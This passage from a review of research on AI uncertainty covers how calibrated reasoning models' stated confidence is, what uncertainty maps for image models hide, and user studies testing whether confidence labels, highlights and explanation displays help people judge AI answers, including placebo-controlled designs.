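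Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, was much worse calibrated on general questions than on mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 on mathematics, where the model was right 59% of the time, and 0.47 on general questions, where it was right 45% of the time. If the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its average confidence was about 94% on mathematics and 92% on general questions, so it hardly changed even though accuracy fell by 14 points.

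Further training that rewarded only correct answers didn't solve this. The ECE fell slightly to 0.32 on mathematics but rose to 0.52 on general questions. Wang and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, which lowered the ECE to 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general questions. The model still chose from a few high percentages, because it learned only from values it tried and it rarely tried low ones. Its accuracy differed by 39 points between two mathematics tests, but its average confidence differed by less than 10 points.

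They solved this by first training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. Adding this stage before the calibration reward reduced the errors to 0.09 and 0.18. On general questions, the extra stage alone cut the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The percentages were then closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but they were less useful for identifying which answers were wrong.

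Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning led to overconfidence, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that it consistently made calibration worse on climate and health questions. That second study, though, asked models to judge how confident experts were in a statement. A model could do this badly and still estimate accurately how likely its own answers were to be right.

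### Does the model's stated confidence match its internal uncertainty?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* notes that a stated percentage is generated text, so it may depend on training patterns, the wording of the request or how fluent the preceding reasoning is.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of the four options of an MMLU question separately and asked whether it was correct. In one version, they read the probability of the token "true", and in the other, the model wrote its confidence as a percentage. Since only one option in four is right, a model that was 100% confident in every option would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.75. The chat versions averaged 0.29 with the token probability but 0.61 with the written percentage, which is not far from 0.75. At least in these models, the token probability was much better calibrated than the written percentage.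 Gemma 3 4B was an exception, with an ECE of 0.65 for the token probability and 0.71 for the percentage.

This seems to contradict earlier work summarised in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which found that after human-feedback training, a model's stated confidence could be more reliable than its output probabilities. But the two comparisons used different internal numbers. A model may give its chosen answer a very high probability and still give "true" a lower one when asked whether that answer is correct. A display of "the model's internal confidence" should therefore specify which probability it uses.

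Models also stated less confidence in an answer when it appeared in the user's message instead of their own. The average written percentage fell by 18 points, and confidence expressed in words such as "high" fell by the equivalent of 27. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the answer in this way to improve calibration. Doing so lowered the ECE by 0.18 and 0.26 respectively, but those reductions are almost the same as the falls in confidence. Most of the options were wrong, so subtracting a fixed amount from every percentage would have had a similar effect. The result doesn't show that the models got better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones.

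*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that some reasoning models became better calibrated when asked to examine their own reasoning, but Claude became more overconfident.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined a model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers. Across 17 tasks and three reasoning models, using both signals from just two samples raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either signal alone, even when that signal had many more samples. Averaging out random noise can't explain this, because extra samples of one signal would have done that too. Each signal therefore contains some information about correctness that the other doesn't, so a tool that shows both would be more informative than one that treats them as interchangeable.

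### Images that have a right answer

An image can be judged wrong only against a reference. For restoration and medical reconstruction, researchers can start with a complete photo or scan, remove some of the information, and compare the model's output with the original. They can also measure coverage, the share of true pixel values that fall inside the model's intervals. If a model's samples have a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, but its actual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, its "90%" intervals extend 3.3 levels either way and contain the true value only about 59% of the time.

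Another simple test does not assume a bell curve. If a model samples correctly from all the images compatible with a damaged one, the original behaves like one more sample. With nine samples and the original, each of the ten images is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value at a given pixel, so the original should fall outside the range of the samples in 20% of cases. If it does so in 50% of cases, the samples are too similar to each other or centred on the wrong value.

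Image models can also overstate their uncertainty, as in the earlier experiment with damaged handwritten digits. Wide intervals make good coverage easy to achieve. Intervals that run from black to white at every pixel always contain the true values but are useless to a doctor, so coverage figures should be reported with the average interval width.

### Prompts with no right answer

A prompt such as "a cute and adorable bunny" has no single correct image, so researchers have to build cases where they know which outputs should be uncertain, such as Gupta and colleagues' grid of nine clusters. The result from that grid is good evidence about ranking in a toy problem, but it doesn't show what a particular score means for a photograph.

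To test an uncertainty score for a text-to-image model, one could mix ordinary prompts with prompts about people the model has never seen and check whether the second group scores higher. The two groups should be equally long and detailed, or a score that only reacts to long prompts could pass. For a score like PUNC, which relies on a caption of the generated picture, one should also check whether the captioner can name the same people in real photographs. If it can't, a name missing from the caption isn't evidence that the image generator failed.

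Calibration is possible if the question is narrow enough to have a right answer. The prompt "three red apples on a table" doesn't determine the lighting or the kind of table, but anyone can count the apples. A tool could learn from checked examples to predict whether the count is right, and its "80%" would mean that 80% of such pictures contain three apples. The label should make clear that the percentage applies only to the apple count, because the same picture could have a physically impossible table.

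### What a map of single pixels hides

Suppose a damaged image has two equally likely originals that differ in $n$ pixels, which are all white in one and all black in the other. If white is 1 and black is 0, each of these pixels has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, so a per-pixel map marks them all as uncertain as possible. The map doesn't show that the pixels change together, so it is equally compatible with $2^n$ images, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 pixels, even though only two can occur.

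Checking calibration pixel by pixel can't detect the problem. Each pixel is given a 50% chance of being white and is white in half of all cases, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration.

The mistake matters when someone uses the map to answer a question about a whole region. Let the 100 pixels be a possible lesion on a scan, which is either there or not. If the pixels varied independently, the number of white ones would have a variance of $100\times0.25 = 25$, so a reader would expect a lesion of about 50 pixels, give or take 5. The correct variance includes the covariance between every pair of pixels:

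$$\frac{n}{4} + n(n-1)\times\frac14 = \frac{n^2}{4}.$$

For $n = 100$, the standard deviation is 50, not 5. The lesion covers either 100 pixels or none, so the 50-pixel lesion that the map suggests never occurs.

The PCA display described in the previous section would reveal the connection, because all the variation lies along one component. To test such a display, one can take images with known originals, subtract the average restoration from each original, and calculate how much of the squared difference lies along the displayed components. In this example, one component accounts for all of it. If the 100 pixels were independent, one component would account for about 1% on average. One can also check coverage along each component, which is how often the original lies within the displayed range.

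But a component can pass the first test perfectly and still include images that can't occur, as the earlier slider between a cat and a dog did. Showing several complete samples avoids this. If two originals are equally likely, five independent samples include both in 15 out of 16 cases. Samples are much less reliable for showing rare possibilities. If the lesion had only a 5% chance of being there, five samples would miss it 77% of the time.

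## What do people conclude from these displays?

Researchers who test a display can measure whether users like it, understand the model better, or rely on the model correctly, which means accepting its right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. A chatbot user might like a coloured confidence label, misread it, and accept as many wrong answers as before.

### Rating a trajectory plot

Lee and colleagues mostly measured how much people liked Diffusion Explainer. They recruited people online who were interested in image generators but said they knew little about AI. Each person learned about Stable Diffusion from both the tool and a highly ranked blog post, with half using the tool first, and then rated both. Of the 56 people in the final sample, 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer. For helping people understand how changing the prompt affects the image, the average rating was 4.16 out of 5 for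 Diffusion Explainer and 2.86 for the blog post.

These ratings measure how much people felt they had learned. Participants also answered three quiz questions after using each tool, but Lee and colleagues used the quiz only to check that people had engaged with the material. They excluded anyone who got fewer than two questions right for either tool. One question was about which guidance scale values the tool offers. A person could pass without knowing what the guidance scale does or what a bend in the trajectory plot means.

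The trajectory plot scored 3.96, the lowest of the eight features people rated, just below the control for moving between steps (3.98). A user who compares the two rabbit curves could wrongly conclude that the words "pixar character" had no effect until late in the run, and still give the plot 5 out of 5.

The comparison with a blog post also can't show how much the plot contributed. The post was static and went into technical detail that the tool left out, so people may have preferred the tool for its animations or its simplicity. A better test would give one group the tool with the plot and another the tool without it, then ask questions with known answers, such as which of two prompt changes had altered the predicted image more by step 10. A third group could see curves from an unrelated pair of prompts. If people who saw the right curves answered no more accurately than this third group,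 they wouldn't be learning anything about those prompts from the plot.

### Rebuilding a target image

Sliders are easier to test because people can use them to do something. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, proposed a task that measures understanding by performance:

1. Draw two random latent vectors and generate an output from each. One output is the starting point and the other is the target.
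2. Show the user both outputs, the distance between them, and how small the distance has to become.
3. Let the user adjust each latent dimension. The output and the distance update immediately.
4. Move on when the distance is small enough, or let the user give up after a set time, which is about twice as long as people typically need.

The software records every adjustment, so researchers can compare speed and efficiency as well as success. Ross and colleagues expected that people could complete the task without understanding the model, but would do it faster and more reliably if they knew what each dimension did.

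Ross and colleagues checked the task on models whose interpretability they already knew. One model of simple shapes had a separate dimension for each of shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. Another was a plain autoencoder, whose dimensions tend to mix these properties. Performance on the task distinguished the two models much more reliably than performance on an older kind of task, in which people guess the value of one hidden dimension after looking at examples. Large groups did the tasks online and smaller groups thought aloud as they worked, which provided evidence that performance was related to understanding. On handwritten digits, performance also differed between training methods that researchers had long assumed, without testing, to be more or less interpretable.

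The distance reading is a weakness, because people can use it instead of understanding the sliders. Suppose there are two sliders, each one unit away from its target value, and moving either by one unit changes the output by a distance of 1. A user ignores the pictures and moves one slider at a time to wherever the distance is smallest. If the sliders change the output in directions at right angles to each other, the user reaches the target in two moves. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance after $m$ moves is

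$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\;\times 0.9^{\,m-1},$$

and it takes 15 moves to get within 0.1 of the target. The mixed-up model is much slower to use even for someone who learns nothing about either model. Good performance is therefore stronger evidence that the dimensions are separate than that the user knows what they mean. Asking people to predict what a slider will do before they move it would test their understanding more directly.

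In 2026, Li and colleagues used a similar task, without a distance reading, to compare LatentGandr's image grids with GANSlider's sliders. Fifteen university students practised on cats or dogs, then recreated six pictures of wild animals with each tool. The final images were about equally close to the targets, as measured in one of StyleGAN2's internal spaces, but LatentGandr took more time and more interactions.

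The paper nevertheless concludes that LatentGandr outperforms methods such as GANSlider. That is a fair claim about how well its local components fitted the data, but not about how well people performed with them. Li and colleagues also argue that some LatentGandr images looked closer to the target than the measured distance suggests. They illustrate this with a selected example, but the argument would be more convincing if independent raters had compared all the images without knowing which tool produced them.

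The students found it easier to choose a starting point with LatentGandr and easier to make fine adjustments with sliders, which suggests that each tool suits a different stage of the work. With both tools, they were sometimes unsure which visual features a control changed, so they could recreate a lion fairly well without understanding the directions they were using. The study can't separate the effect of local components from that of grids, because the tools differed in both. Li and colleagues had built a version with local components on sliders, and including it in the experiment would have helped. Sliders for random directions would have shown how far people can get by trial and error alone.

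### Highlighting code that needs editing

Uncertainty displays are supposed to help people find mistakes. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal et al., 2023) tested whether they do by asking 30 programmers to work with flawed code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The study compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens a programmer would be most likely to change.

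Highlighting low-probability tokens helped programmers no more than showing code without highlights, on a variety of measures. Highlighting likely edits helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they found these highlights more useful. In one example, the code had 1 where it needed −1. The likely-edit highlights marked the line with the mistake, while the probability highlights marked the function's name, which was correct but had many reasonable alternatives.

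The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key, because Vasconcelos and colleagues based them on corrections that other programmers had already made to the same code. Nine programmers took part, six on each task, and a token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it. A real tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps by learning from records of past edits, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. Their result shows that people benefit from knowing where the errors probably are, but a working tool would probably help less.

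The experiment also shows that a display can be useful without being faithful. The low-probability highlights displayed a number that Codex had computed, but they didn't help. The more useful highlights were based on other programmers' behaviour and contained no information about what had happened inside Codex.

### Uncertainty in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues measured reliance in an experiment where 192 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions after reading GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could also open links in the answer or search the web. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other three groups also saw either red shading on uncertain words, a diagram with a percentage for each argument, or a bar for the answer as a whole.

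| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in that column were not significant. The shaded words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI, although the shading was meant to draw attention to doubtful words. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right, but also from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a person's expected accuracy is

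$$\tfrac12\big(a_{\text{right}} + 1 - a_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where each $a$ is the rate of agreement with that kind of answer. This gives about 66% with or without the shading, because the extra agreement with right answers and the extra agreement with wrong ones cancel out. People trusted the AI more but were no better at telling when to trust it.

An earlier study, which Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) cite in *When Should I Trust This?*, found the opposite change. There, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to rely too heavily on the AI, but also more likely to reject its correct answers. In both studies, much of the effect was a general shift in trust.

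People checked less when they saw the diagram of arguments. They clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. If so, that is a risk, because the diagram's percentages came from the same model as the answer. The diagram and the bar also made people less confident in their own answers, which might help someone who is overconfident but didn't lead to better answers here.

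The lack of improvement may be partly due to the questions. Villavicencio and colleagues write that they balanced the question set for whether the AI was right and for how much uncertainty it displayed. If they balanced these independently, so that wrong answers displayed no more uncertainty than right ones, even someone who read the display perfectly couldn't have used it to spot the errors. Testing the same displays with uncertainty scores known to be higher for wrong answers would show whether the questions were part of the problem.

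The study was designed to compare levels of detail, but the displays also looked quite different and didn't all use the same kind of score. This makes it hard to tell whether people agreed more often because the display marked single words, because it used colour, or because most words had little or no shading and so looked safe.

### Deciding what to check

People seldom have time to check all of a long answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool, also called U-Lens, that marks specific points in an answer, such as a date or a claimed connection between two events. It lists them in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each one, and suggests a way to check it. The comparison display only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

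Eighteen regular users of language models prepared AI-written background material for a teammate, with only five checks for each text. They used U-Lens for one text and the labels for another. With U-Lens, they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, reported less mental effort and wrote better notes for their teammate. They also used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without an error, compared with 1.75 when they had only the labels.

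Their judgements about the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that wasn't significant. These figures are hard to compare because U-Lens directed people to different statements. About 97% of the statements they checked with U-Lens contained an error, compared with about 65% with the labels, so someone who called every statement wrong would have been right at those rates. U-Lens was good at leading people to errors, but many people still failed to recognise them.

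Some of the analyses may have left out two of the 18 participants. Eighteen people with five checks each make 90 judgements, but the published average is 72.5%, and 72.5% of 90 isn't a whole number. 72.5% is 58 out of 80, which fits 16 people, as do the figures for wasted checks.

Counting wasted checks also doesn't capture errors that people never looked for. One participant told Mei and colleagues that they would never check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, and six worried about reading in fragments. A tool that marks five real errors and misses ten others could get a perfect score on this measure. Counting the errors left in the final text would better test whether the teammate received a more reliable text.

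### Confidence labels that are sometimes false

All these experiments used displays that the designers had computed in good faith. A convincing display with no connection to the model might have received the same ratings or made people feel just as well informed. To find out, researchers have to show some people a false or random display without telling them in advance.

Warren and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that recommended watering the snake plant every day. Most people also saw a confidence indicator, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious phrase. The level of confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right,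 so many of the indicators were misleading.

People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary label influenced people's judgements as much as the answer's correctness did. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between label and correctness, and therefore no sign that people discounted the label when the answer was wrong.

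If the two effects simply add, we can estimate what a more reliable label would do. Suppose a label is appropriate with probability $r$, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers would then be about

$$0.15 + 0.15\,(2r-1).$$

An arbitrary label has $r = 0.5$ and leaves the gap at 0.15. A perfect label would double the gap to 0.30, and a label that was always wrong would reduce it to zero. So the same design could help people or mislead them, depending entirely on how accurate the label was. But even a perfect label would have a modest effect, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9.

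Participants in the experiment rated the answer from a screenshot alone and did not have to act on it. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time, most often by looking things up online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. A misleading label might matter less when people check answers themselves, but it could also persuade them not to check.

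When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Trust also fell further among people shown high confidence than among those shown low confidence, so Warren and colleagues recommend erring on the side of low confidence. However, the high-confidence group had trusted the chatbot more to begin with, so part of its larger fall may just reflect that initial difference.

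They also interviewed eight young users about what a confidence indicator means. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that a chatbot showing high confidence had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the chatbot had checked the answer.

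### Placebo explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations against a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but isn't supposed to help. Judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real explanation. Their average confidence was nearly the same in all three conditions, and none of the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. A study without the placebo might have presented the increase from 45.0% to 47.9% as a benefit of explaining, though about a quarter of that increase also appeared with the placebo.

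The judges in this experiment were two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about people. The experiment also couldn't detect small effects. Each of the two explanation conditions had 240 judgements. Even if every judgement is independent, the standard error of the difference between the conditions is about 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the observed difference. The three-way comparison is still a good design for human studies.

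People may spot false explanations more easily when they can compare them with others. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses regardless of the type of explanation, but false explanations reduced their trust when they ranked several responses side by side. Most users of a chatbot or an image generator see only one display at a time, so a study that shows true and false displays together could make people look more discerning than they normally are.

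### Building a fair false display

A false display has to be believable. If researchers shuffled the colours in a chatbot's answer at random, many highlights would land on words such as "the", and people might notice. Swapping the colours of similar words, such as two dates or two names, would be better because it would keep the same amount of colour in plausible places. For a slider labelled "smile", the false version could use a direction that changes the face by a similar amount without affecting the smile. The real slider's preview images would need to be changed in the same way, or people would see the mismatch immediately.

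Interpreting the result requires three groups. Suppose people who see an AI's answers without colours make the right decision 65% of the time and rate their trust at 3.0 out of 5. With swapped colours, they are right 64% of the time and their trust is 3.5. With the real colours, they are right 70% of the time and their trust is 3.6. The real colours contain useful information, because people are right about 6 percentage points more often with them than with swapped colours. But most of the extra trust comes from having colours at all, since swapped colours raise trust by 0.5 and the real ones add only another 0.1.

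To find out whether people have learned something true about the model, researchers could add a false display to the prediction test described earlier. But even if people predicted much better with the real display than with the false one, this would show only that the real one is useful. The highlights based on other programmers' edits would probably pass such a test easily.
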